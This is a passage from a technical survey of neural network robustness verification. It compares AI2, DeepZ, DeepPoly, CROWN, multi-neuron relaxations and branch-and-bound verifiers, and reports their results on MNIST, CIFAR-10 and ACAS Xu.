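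Both the split and the join can add points. Cutting a zonotope usually leaves a piece that is not a zonotope, so AI2 covers it with a larger zonotope. In the four-point example, the first value lies between −2 and 2 after the weighted sum, but the zonotope that covers its positive part still reaches down to −1. The analysis then allows an output of −1 after the ReLU, which no ReLU can produce. AI2 can still prove that the second output is at least as large as the first, but not that the first is at least 0.

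AI2 can also postpone the join by keeping a set of up to N zonotopes. When the set grows too large, it joins two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have nearby centres. Two zonotopes are enough to describe the hidden layer of the two-neuron network exactly, one where only a can be positive and one where only b can be. In each, y is at least −4. A complete verifier would use the same case analysis, but AI2 limits the number of cases in advance and loses precision when it joins them.

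### AI2's results and the comparison with Reluplex

Gehr and colleagues tested robustness to brightening. For a threshold δ, every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ can independently become brighter, up to 1, while all other pixels stay fixed. In one example, with δ = 0.085, only 84 of the image's 784 pixels can change. These regions are much smaller than the boxes in most robustness queries, where every pixel can change, so δ is not comparable to the ε in those queries.

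AI2's evaluation used ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 queries per network. The convolutional networks had four convolutional layers, two MaxPool layers and three fully connected layers. AI2 finished each query within a minute and a half on the MNIST network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 network, which had about 53,000 neurons. On the MNIST network, AI2 proved 80% of the queries with zonotopes at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, and none with boxes. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10.

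The largest fully connected network had nine layers of 200 neurons. (Urban and Miné say AI2 handled fully connected networks of up to 18,000 neurons, but the AI2 paper gives 1,800.) On MNIST, boxes proved 11 of the 60 queries, single zonotopes 43, and sets of up to 64 zonotopes 45. The figure of 45 may be wrong, because the paper also states that the sets proved more queries than single zonotopes at each of four values of δ, which would make the total at least 47.

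Reluplex ran on the fully connected MNIST networks with a limit of one hour per query:

| Network | AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 57 of 60 proved | 3 of 60 proved |
| 9 layers of 200 neurons | 45 of 60 proved | 0 of 60 proved |

AI2 needed a few minutes per query on these networks, and less than ten seconds on average with single zonotopes. When run without a time limit, Reluplex often took more than 24 hours on queries that AI2 had proved. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved roughly the same queries, and AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex crashed on some.

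The comparison shows that an incomplete method could prove many queries that Reluplex could not, but it counts only proofs, and Reluplex also found counterexamples to some of the properties on the nine-layer network, which AI2 cannot do. Reluplex was the only other verifier in the comparison. Gehr and colleagues call AI2 the first system to certify convolutional networks, but Wong and Kolter and Tjeng and colleagues were verifying convolutional MNIST classifiers at about the same time.

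AI2 was also used to compare methods of training for robustness. Each input region was a line segment starting at the original image and running in the direction chosen by a one-step gradient attack, and AI2 looked for the longest segment it could prove safe. The average length over 20 images was 0.026 for an ordinary MNIST network, 0.031 and 0.042 for networks with two defences based on one-step attacks, and 0.209 for a network trained on projected gradient descent. These proofs cover only one direction per image, so they don't rule out attacks in other directions.

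### DeepZ: one formula for each ReLU

Joining zonotopes is slow and imprecise. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), replaced the split and join with a single formula. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation x between l and u, their verifier, DeepZ, sets the output to

y = λx + μ + μη, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here η is a new noise term that covers the gap between the lines λx and λx + 2μ, which enclose the ReLU. Other pairs of parallel lines would also be valid, but slope λ gives the smallest area. For x between −1 and 3, the area is 3, compared with 4 for lines of slope 1.

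In the two-neuron network, both ReLUs have bounds of −4 and 4, so λ is 1/2 and μ is 1. The calculation is:

- a = (2η1 + 2η2)/2 + 1 + η3 = η1 + η2 + 1 + η3
- b = (−2η1 − 2η2)/2 + 1 + η4 = −η1 − η2 + 1 + η4
- y = −a − b = −2 − η3 − η4

The input terms cancel, which bounds y between −4 and 0. This is the true range, and it proves that y is always greater than −5.

Fast-Lin uses the same lines, and the two tools have the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks. Fast-Lin substitutes backwards from each neuron to the inputs, while DeepZ carries the noise terms forward through the network once. DeepZ's running time therefore depends on the number of noise terms, which rises with the number of unstable ReLUs. On a six-layer MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin, with both on a single thread. AI2 was slower than either and proved much less.

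Singh and colleagues also report that the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues always timed out. They limited each run to ten minutes, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues had allowed up to 45 minutes per image, so the timeouts are weak evidence about the quality of the dual bounds.

The evaluation of larger networks used a parallel version of DeepZ and the first 100 test images. The networks below were trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotope bounds.

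| Network | Hidden units | ε | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |

DeepZ could also prove robustness for networks trained on attacks. On one of these, a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units trained with ε = 0.3, it proved 95% of the queries at ε = 0.04.

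### DeepPoly: two lines and two numbers

A zonotope requires the upper and lower lines at a ReLU to be parallel. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced a domain without this restriction. Its verifier, DeepPoly, stores a lower and an upper linear bound for each neuron in terms of earlier neurons, along with a lower and an upper numeric bound.

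DeepPoly represents a weighted sum exactly, because both linear bounds are the sum itself. It then computes the numeric bounds by backward substitution. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the top line of the triangle, and the lower bound is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever encloses the smaller area.

Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but the number of constraints could grow exponentially. A later neuron that adds the outputs of p such ReLUs would have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each combination of lines.

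The linear bounds also matter when comparing two outputs. In Singh and colleagues' example, the network has two hidden layers and two inputs between −1 and 1. DeepPoly bounds the first output between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Because these ranges overlap, they are not enough to prove that the first output is always larger. DeepPoly therefore adds a neuron that computes the difference between the outputs. One hidden neuron contributes equally to both outputs, so its contribution cancels in the difference. DeepPoly then bounds the difference between 1 and 4, which proves that the first output is always larger.

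### How DeepPoly differs from CROWN

For ReLU networks, DeepPoly and CROWN use the same upper line, choose the lower line by the same area rule, and substitute backwards in the same way. Their lower lines differ only when l and u are equally far from zero, where DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 and CROWN uses y ≥ x. This happens in the two-neuron network, but both choices give the exact range for y, from −4 to 0.

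The two groups probably found the rule independently. Zhang and colleagues released their paper on CROWN, a generalisation of Fast-Lin, in November 2018, and the DeepPoly paper appeared in January 2019. Singh and colleagues test DeepPoly against Fast-Lin but not against CROWN, the most similar method, which they do not cite. DeepPoly and CROWN should give nearly the same bounds on ReLU networks with box-shaped input regions.

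The other differences are larger:

| | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Machine learning | Program analysis |
| Arithmetic behind the proof | Real numbers | Floating-point numbers, with safe rounding |
| Input region | Balls in several norms, including boxes | Boxes |
| Tanh from −1 to 1 | Lines about 0.11 apart | Lines about 0.68 apart |
| MaxPool | Added later by CNN-Cert | Included |
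| Main measurement | Largest distance certified | Share of images proved at a fixed ε |

To account for rounding, DeepPoly replaces each coefficient with a small interval and, like ReluVal, rounds outwards. DeepZ takes similar precautions, but Fast-Lin does not.

DeepPoly's rule for tanh and sigmoid is simpler than CROWN's but looser when the input range includes zero. It draws one line through each end point of the curve and gives both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at those points. For tanh between −1 and 1, both lines have a slope of about 0.42. CROWN's tangents follow the curve much more closely.

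For MaxPool, DeepPoly bounds the output below by the input with the highest lower bound and above by the largest upper bound of any input. If one input is certain to be the largest, DeepPoly sets the output equal to that input. For two inputs that each range from 0 to 1, the upper bound is always 1. This is exact when both inputs are 1 but looser than CNN-Cert's bound of 0.5 when both are 0.

### Results for DeepPoly and DeepZ

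Singh and colleagues compared the tools on the first 100 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The percentages are therefore not verified accuracy, which would count misclassified images as failures. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly proved more and was also faster:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | 4 times |
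| MNIST, 4 layers | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | 2.5 times |
| MNIST, 6 layers, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | Over 2 times |
| MNIST, 6 layers, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | Over 2 times |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | 7 times |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% | 5 times |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | 4.5 times |

The gain on the tanh network is surprising because DeepZ and DeepPoly use the same lines when a neuron's range includes zero. When the range lies entirely on one side of zero, DeepPoly replaces one of DeepZ's parallel lines with the line joining the curve's end points, which halves the enclosed area. Most of the gain probably comes from these neurons, because tighter bounds in one layer also narrow the ranges in the next.

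The results on large convolutional networks, all trained with DiffAI, were different:

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Time, DeepZ | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
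| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly took 3 to 10 times as long as DeepZ and proved at most 7 percentage points more. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on few earlier neurons, and DeepZ's implementation takes better advantage of this.

In the DeepPoly paper's experiments, DeepZ proved slightly more properties than DeepPoly on the MNIST network with 34,688 hidden units at ε = 0.2, and on a smaller DiffAI network for ε up to 0.1. These results contradict the paper's statement that DeepPoly was always more precise than the other tools. One reason may be that DiffAI had trained both networks to have tight zonotope bounds. DeepPoly also chooses its lower line with the area rule, which is a heuristic, so the line can be worse than DeepZ's for a particular query.

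The difference in speed still affects which tool researchers choose. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that DeepPoly was about eight times slower than DeepZ in an MNIST experiment with 750,000 queries, and leaves DeepPoly out of its main evaluation for this reason. But *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers of its kind. Researchers have also extended it to other architectures, including recurrent networks for speech in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

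### Proving robustness to rotation

A box describes independent pixel changes well, but rotating an image changes many pixels together. Each pixel of the rotated image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, with weights that depend on the angle. A box that contains all the rotated images therefore also contains a huge number of images that are not rotations of the original.

Singh and colleagues divided the range of rotation angles into smaller parts, computed a box for each, and ran DeepPoly on every box. They tested one image of a 3 on the MNIST network with 610 hidden units. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees.

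| Boxes checked | Angle intervals used to compute each box | Time to compute boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

Each of the 220 boxes covers half a degree. Interval arithmetic was too imprecise even over that range, so the successful attempt divided each half-degree into 300 smaller intervals and took the smallest box containing all the results. This tightened the boxes without requiring more runs of DeepPoly.

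Singh and colleagues describe this as the first proof of robustness to rotations with this kind of interpolation. The proof covers a single image and a small network, and took about eight minutes. The method of dividing the angles could also be used with other verifiers that accept boxes, including CROWN, to check the same 220 regions.

### When a proof fails

None of the three tools returns a counterexample. When a proof fails, either the property is false or the shapes are too loose to prove it, and the result does not show which.

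On the two-neuron network, DeepZ bounds y between −4 and 0, so it cannot prove that y is always greater than −3. This property is false, since the input (2, 2) gives y = −4. DeepZ also bounds a between −2 and 4, so it cannot prove that a is always greater than −1, even though a is a ReLU output and is never negative. A failed proof therefore does not show whether the property is false, and finding the counterexample to the first property requires an attack or a complete verifier.

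When DeepPoly fails to prove a condition for a whole region, its linear bounds can still show that the condition holds for part of it. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) uses these bounds to identify the inputs in that part when the permitted outputs form a convex set. Splitting the region first can enlarge the part proved safe.

Singh and colleagues note that DeepPoly could become complete by repeatedly splitting the input region. But on image networks this would have the same problem as ReluVal, which usually timed out on MNIST at larger distances. The ETH group instead improved the bounds, adding mixed-integer programming in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) and later bounding several ReLUs together in kPoly.

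## The limits of single-neuron relaxations and the return to search

By early 2019, researchers had derived nearly the same bounds from dual linear programs, backward substitution and abstract interpretation. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) placed all three approaches in one framework and proved that they share a limit.

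Every method in the framework replaces each activation function with a convex region that depends only on that neuron's pre-activation and its bounds. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle. The best possible result therefore comes from a linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable ReLU and the tightest neuron bounds that such linear programs can prove. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's backward pass can match this result but not beat it. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

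Changing one sign in the two-neuron network shows the effect. Let a = ReLU(x1 + x2) as before, but let b = ReLU(x1 − x2), with y = −a − b and both inputs still between −2 and 2. If both ReLUs are active, a + b equals 2·x1, which is at most 4. If only one is active, its output is at most 4. The true minimum of y is therefore still −4. Both pre-activations again lie between −4 and 4, so the triangles give

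- a ≤ (x1 + x2 + 4)/2
- b ≤ (x1 − x2 + 4)/2

These add up to a + b ≤ x1 + 4, which can reach 6. At the input (2, 0), for example, the relaxation allows both ReLUs to output 3, although both really output 2. The resulting bound on y is −6, so no method in the framework can prove that y is always greater than −5.

Solving the dual of the relaxed problem does not tighten the bound, because Salman and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same optimum. Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown that their own dual has the same limit for ReLU networks. Salman and colleagues extend this result to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, and to MaxPool layers whose windows do not overlap.

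### Solving the linear program exactly

The barrier would matter little if the best linear program gave a close estimate of a network's true robustness. To test this, Salman and colleagues solved it exactly, which takes two linear programs per hidden neuron for each image. The computation took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The middle columns show proven upper bounds on the error under attack. The last column shows results from the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify, with a time limit of one hour per image.

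| Training | ε | Wong and Kolter's bound | Exact linear program | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16–13.48% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% |
| On attacks | 0.03 | 13.40% | 10.04% | 4.18–5.78% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% |

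On the ordinary network at ε = 0.02, the exact linear program proved about 9% more of the test images robust, but more than half of the gap to MIPVerify's upper limit remained. It almost closed the gap for the network in the last row, but that network is of little use because it misclassifies 39% of unaltered images.

In a second experiment, they searched for the largest ε each method could certify on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which an attack succeeded. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Part of this gap may exist because the attack does not always find the nearest adversarial example. The comparison with MIPVerify is stronger evidence because it does not depend on an attack alone.

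Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier need not prevent certified training, since a network can learn to suit a loose bound. For networks not trained for verification, they suggest reducing three sources of error: the relaxation ignores how neurons in a layer depend on each other, loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later layers, and every unstable ReLU adds some error.

### Relaxing more than one ReLU input

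The ETH group's kPoly (2019) relaxes small groups of ReLUs in the same layer together. For two ReLUs, it computes a convex region that contains the possible values from all four phase combinations. In the modified network, a + b is at most 4 in every combination, so it is at most 4 throughout the joint region, and y is at least −4. A group of k ReLUs can have 2^k combinations, so the groups must stay small. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that any verifier that works with pre-activation bounds, including CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, can add such constraints.

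*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time but takes the neuron's separate inputs into account, as Anderson and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding does. It removes the 0/1 variable from that encoding, which leaves inequalities that a bound-propagation method can use directly. For the modified network, these include a ≤ x2 + 2 and b ≤ 2 − x2, which again add up to a + b ≤ 4.

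Their verifier FastC2V picks one of these inequalities at a time. It starts with DeepPoly's lines and substitutes backwards to find the input at which the relaxation reaches its bound. It then works forwards to compute each neuron's value in the relaxation at that input. If a ReLU's value violates any of the new inequalities, FastC2V replaces that ReLU's upper line with the most violated one and substitutes backwards again. A slower version, OptC2V, adds the violated inequalities to a linear program.

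In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published a semidefinite relaxation for deep networks. It describes a ReLU with pre-activation p and output a by the conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ p and a(a − p) = 0. It then replaces the products of variables with matrix entries, as in the group's certificate for one hidden layer. These entries let the relaxation represent dependencies between neurons in the same layer. For the modified network, the bound is −2 − 2√2, or about −4.83, which is enough to prove the property.

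However, the matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons. Salman and colleagues also note that the relaxation is not always tighter than the triangle, for example when each layer has only one neuron, and that it was unclear how to extend it to activations other than ReLU.

### Exact bounds for selected neurons

RefineZono (2019), also from the ETH group, combines fast bounds with slower linear and mixed-integer programming, which it uses to tighten the bounds on selected neurons. The tighter bounds narrow the relaxations in later layers. If a further neuron in the modified network has pre-activation y + 5, the triangles give bounds of −1 and 5, so its ReLU is unstable. An exact solver raises the lower bound to 1, which makes the ReLU stable. Refinement works best in the early layers, because the exact problem for a deeper neuron includes more unstable ReLUs.

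Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared these approaches on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image. The last row gives the number of images on which their attack failed, which is the most that any verifier could prove robust.

| Method | MNIST, 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST, small convolutional, ε = 0.12 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
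|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Triangle linear programs | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| FastC2V | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| OptC2V | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| RefineZono | 316 | 179 | 347 |
| kPoly | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Attack failed | 911 | 746 | 482 |

The method in the second row solves linear programs for every neuron, so its results are another measure of the barrier. On the fully connected network, it took 47 minutes per image and verified only 48 more images than DeepPoly. FastC2V verified more images than the linear programs did on all three networks, and took about a fiftieth of the time on the fully connected one.

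Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took the counts for RefineZono and kPoly from the kPoly paper, which reports average times of 4 to 15 minutes for RefineZono and 40 seconds to 8 minutes for kPoly. Those times come from different hardware. Differences in implementation may also explain why RefineZono verified slightly fewer CIFAR-10 images than DeepPoly.

Even OptC2V left 383 images undecided on the fully connected network. Including more neurons in each relaxation would help, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proved that multi-neuron relaxations also have a barrier. It also showed that they become complete if the verifier splits the input region into suitable convex parts.

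### Fast bounds inside branch and bound

Splitting ReLUs into phases also gets past the barrier. In the modified network, three cases are enough: b inactive, b active with a inactive, and both active. In each case, simple bounds give y ≥ −4.

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers such as BaBSR solved a linear program for each subproblem. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of these linear programs with CROWN-style backward substitution. This had seemed impractical because the bounds were too loose and could not be used to detect impossible combinations of phases.

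CROWN chooses the slope α of each unstable ReLU's lower line, y ≥ αx, by a fixed rule. The verifier instead optimises these slopes to tighten the bounds. The lower bound on a alone is −4α, so gradient steps that lower the slope from 1/2 to 0 raise the bound from −2 to its exact value, 0. In a larger network, the verifier adjusts all the slopes together by gradient descent, keeping each between 0 and 1.

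With fixed neuron bounds, the best slopes give the same result as the triangle linear program. But the hidden neurons' bounds also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so the verifier can tighten them while it optimises the output bound. It can therefore get a tighter result than the linear program in earlier branch-and-bound verifiers, which optimised only the output and kept the hidden bounds fixed. The result still stays within Salman and colleagues' barrier, which already assumes the tightest hidden bounds.

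The other obstacle is that a bound-propagation method can fix a ReLU's phase without restricting the inputs to those that produce it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLUs that both receive the same input x, between −1 and 1. The network subtracts one output from the other, so its result is always 0, and the query asks for a proof that it is never negative. Splitting both ReLUs produces four cases:

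| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Output formula | Lower bound | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x − x | 0 | Yes |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 − 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Active | Inactive | x − 0 | −1 | No |
| Inactive | Active | 0 − x | −1 | No |

The last two cases prevent a proof, and no ReLU remains to split. A linear program can rule them out because it includes the conditions x ≥ 0 and x < 0 together. Xu and colleagues prove that their search is complete if a linear program detects every impossible case once all the ReLUs have fixed phases. Their verifier calls the linear solver only once 12,000 subproblems are pending. If the solver settles one of them, the verifier checks the parent subproblem it was split from, since settling the parent also removes all the parent's other branches.

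Backward substitution is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do well, so the verifier can bound a batch of 200 or 400 subproblems at once. It runs 100 gradient steps on the original problem and at most ten on each later batch.

### Runtimes against earlier complete verifiers

The main test used three CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). Each query tested whether an image could be mistaken for one particular wrong class. The table gives average times, with the share of queries that timed out after one hour in brackets.

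| Method | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 1,462 s (16.5%) | 2,172 s (46.2%) | 3,088 s (79.4%) | 2,843 s (73.6%) |
| BaBSR | 523 s (0%) | 2,875 s (35.2%) | 3,326 s (50.3%) | 2,855 s (54.0%) |
| Linear programs with learned branching | 207 s (0%) | 1,255 s (15.6%) | 1,642 s (19.0%) | 1,846 s (18.4%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 16 s (0%) | 628 s (13.4%) | 511 s (11.4%) | 230 s (4.4%) |
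| *Fast and Complete* | 12 s (0%) | 634 s (13.0%) | 375 s (8.5%) | 82 s (1.6%) |

The new verifier was 4.5 to 44 times faster than BaBSR. It explored many more subproblems but spent far less time on each. On the Wide network, it averaged about 53,000 subproblems at 7 milliseconds each, while BaBSR averaged 455 at more than 7 seconds each. On ACAS Xu, by contrast, BaBSB had gained over Planet by exploring fewer subproblems and spending longer on each.

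The benchmark's designers labelled a Base query hard if BaBSR needed more than 2,400 seconds, so BaBSR was bound to do badly on the hard queries. Its timeouts bias the comparison in its favour, because each counts as only one hour, which makes the reported speed-ups too small.

Lagrangian decomposition, which Bunel and others developed at about the same time, is a closer comparison because it also ran on the graphics processor, avoided linear programs and used BaBSR's rule for choosing splits. The two methods were almost equally fast on Base, though *Fast and Complete* was nearly three times faster on Deep. Much of the advantage over older verifiers therefore came from replacing the linear solver with bounds that suit parallel hardware, and only part of it came from optimising the slopes.

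Parallel hardware alone did not make the program faster than BaBSR. It was slightly slower when it processed splits in batches without optimised slopes, but 2 to 10 times faster when it used optimised slopes and processed one split at a time. Xu and colleagues also report that it clearly beat BaBSR on a single processor core with no graphics processor.

### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The program's successor, α,β-CROWN, adds the split conditions to the bound propagation itself. It also uses cutting planes, and for smaller networks it can pass the neuron bounds to a mixed-integer solver. It took first place in the 2026 verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

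The next two tools also combine fast bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck, in second place, uses slope optimisation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT, in third place, is based on abstract interpretation and splits either inputs or ReLUs. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, is structured like an SMT solver and learns from conflicts, as Planet did.

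Ladner and colleagues add up scores across benchmarks, so a tool that supports few kinds of network loses points however fast it is. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that tries an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and never splits the problem. It came ninth of 13, ahead of nnenum, perhaps partly because it entered every benchmark while nnenum entered 12.

Recent papers describe complete verification as branch and bound, the framing that Bunel and colleagues proposed in 2017. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls branch and bound the state of the art. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues say that both SMT-based solvers and bound-propagation tools can be viewed as forms of it. The paper's co-authors include Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who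 created Reluplex, and Huan Zhang, who helped create CROWN.

Davis and colleagues tested one branching method in both α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Before choosing a ReLU to split, the method tries several candidates and looks two splits ahead. It sped up both tools and let them solve up to 57% more queries. Techniques from SAT solving have also returned. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves conflict clauses from earlier queries and uses a SAT solver to discard branches that contradict them.

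Differences between the two kinds of verifier still affect which techniques they can share. If a trial split tightens a neuron's bounds in both phases, Marabou keeps the tighter bounds for the rest of the search. Davis and colleagues did not do this in α,β-CROWN because tighter neuron bounds can make CROWN's result looser. For a ReLU with bounds of −1 and 0.9, CROWN's area rule chooses the lower line y ≥ 0. If the lower bound rises to −0.8, the rule switches to y ≥ x, and the lower bound on the ReLU's output falls from 0 to −0.8.

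## From ACAS Xu to MNIST and CIFAR-10 robustness queries

*Fast and Complete* tests its verifier on image classifiers that have little in common with the ACAS Xu networks on which Reluplex was first tested. Between 2017 and 2020, the typical query changed from checking a written safety rule to checking whether a small change to an image can alter its predicted class. Different methods suited the new queries. During the same period, researchers began to train networks so that verifiers could handle them, which makes it harder to tell how much the verifiers had improved.

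### What the new queries ask

The table compares the ACAS Xu properties with robustness queries on the two image data sets.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Region | Ranges written for each property | Usually ε = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 | Usually ε = 2/255 or 8/255 |
| ReLUs in typical networks | 300 | 4,804 (small), 48,064 (large) | 6,244 (small), 62,464 (large), 107,496 (residual) |
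| Queries | 171 in the Reluplex paper | 10,000 test images for each ε | 10,000 test images for each ε |

With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual distances for networks trained to be robust are ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On the usual 255-level scale, these allow changes of about 25 levels and two levels, respectively. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so they stay readable under much larger changes than CIFAR-10 images do. For ordinary MNIST networks, Salman and colleagues used 0.02 and 0.03.

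Katz and colleagues had already run some robustness queries on ACAS Xu, around five inputs of one network. But a robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, whereas property 1 covers every situation with a distant, slow intruder.

### Data sets from 2017 to 2020

The table gives the year in which each method first appeared and the data sets that its developers used.

| Year | Method | Networks with 5 or 6 inputs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
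|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | ACAS Xu | – | – |
| 2017 | Planet | Vehicle collisions | Yes | – |
| 2017 | BaB and BaBSB | ACAS Xu, vehicle collisions | Odd or even digits | – |
| 2017 | Wong and Kolter's dual bound | – | Yes | – |
| 2017 | MIPVerify | – | Yes | In a later version |
| 2018 | Raghunathan and colleagues' certificate | – | Yes | – |
| 2018 | Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | – | Yes | Yes |
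| 2018 | Fast-Lin | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | AI2 | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | ReluVal | ACAS Xu | Yes | – |
| 2018 | Neurify | ACAS Xu | Yes | – |
| 2018 | CROWN | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | DeepZ | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 | DeepPoly | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | NNV | ACAS Xu | – | – |
| 2020 | FastC2V | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | *Fast and Complete* | – | – | Yes |

Three of the five methods from 2017 have results on networks with five or six inputs. All eight methods from 2018 have MNIST results, but only ReluVal and Neurify also have ACAS Xu results. The change was therefore quick and came largely from new groups that started with image classifiers. ACAS Xu remained in use, and some papers not listed here also relied on it, such as the 2020 paper on face lattices.

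### Why the data sets changed

Published papers give some of the reasons for the move to image classifiers. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, chose perturbations bounded in the l-infinity norm because research on adversarial examples and verification used them most often. They call this kind of query a canonical benchmark. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* begins with defences that had seemed to work until better attacks were found. A verifier could settle whether such a defence worked, but it had to run on the image classifiers the defence was meant to protect.

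Those classifiers were also easy to get. Tjeng and colleagues took many of their networks from other groups' public code and could compare their results with the bounds those groups had published. Bunel and colleagues give another reason for adding image networks, arguing that a fair evaluation of verifiers has to include convolutional layers because they are so common in computer vision.

The ease of producing queries probably contributed to the shift too, although this is an inference. Katz and colleagues had to write ten rules for ACAS Xu, and judging whether a counterexample was a real fault required knowledge of the system. Researchers can make a robustness query from a labelled test image without that expertise.

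Publishing at machine-learning conferences may have encouraged verification researchers to use MNIST and CIFAR-10, which most readers there already knew, but this effect is also uncertain. Reluplex and Planet appeared at conferences on formal verification, while Wong and Kolter's method and Fast-Lin appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. But researchers who already worked on image classifiers would have chosen both the data sets and the conferences anyway. AI2 used the same two data sets and appeared at a security conference, so the choice of conference cannot fully explain the choice of data sets.

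### How the ranking changed

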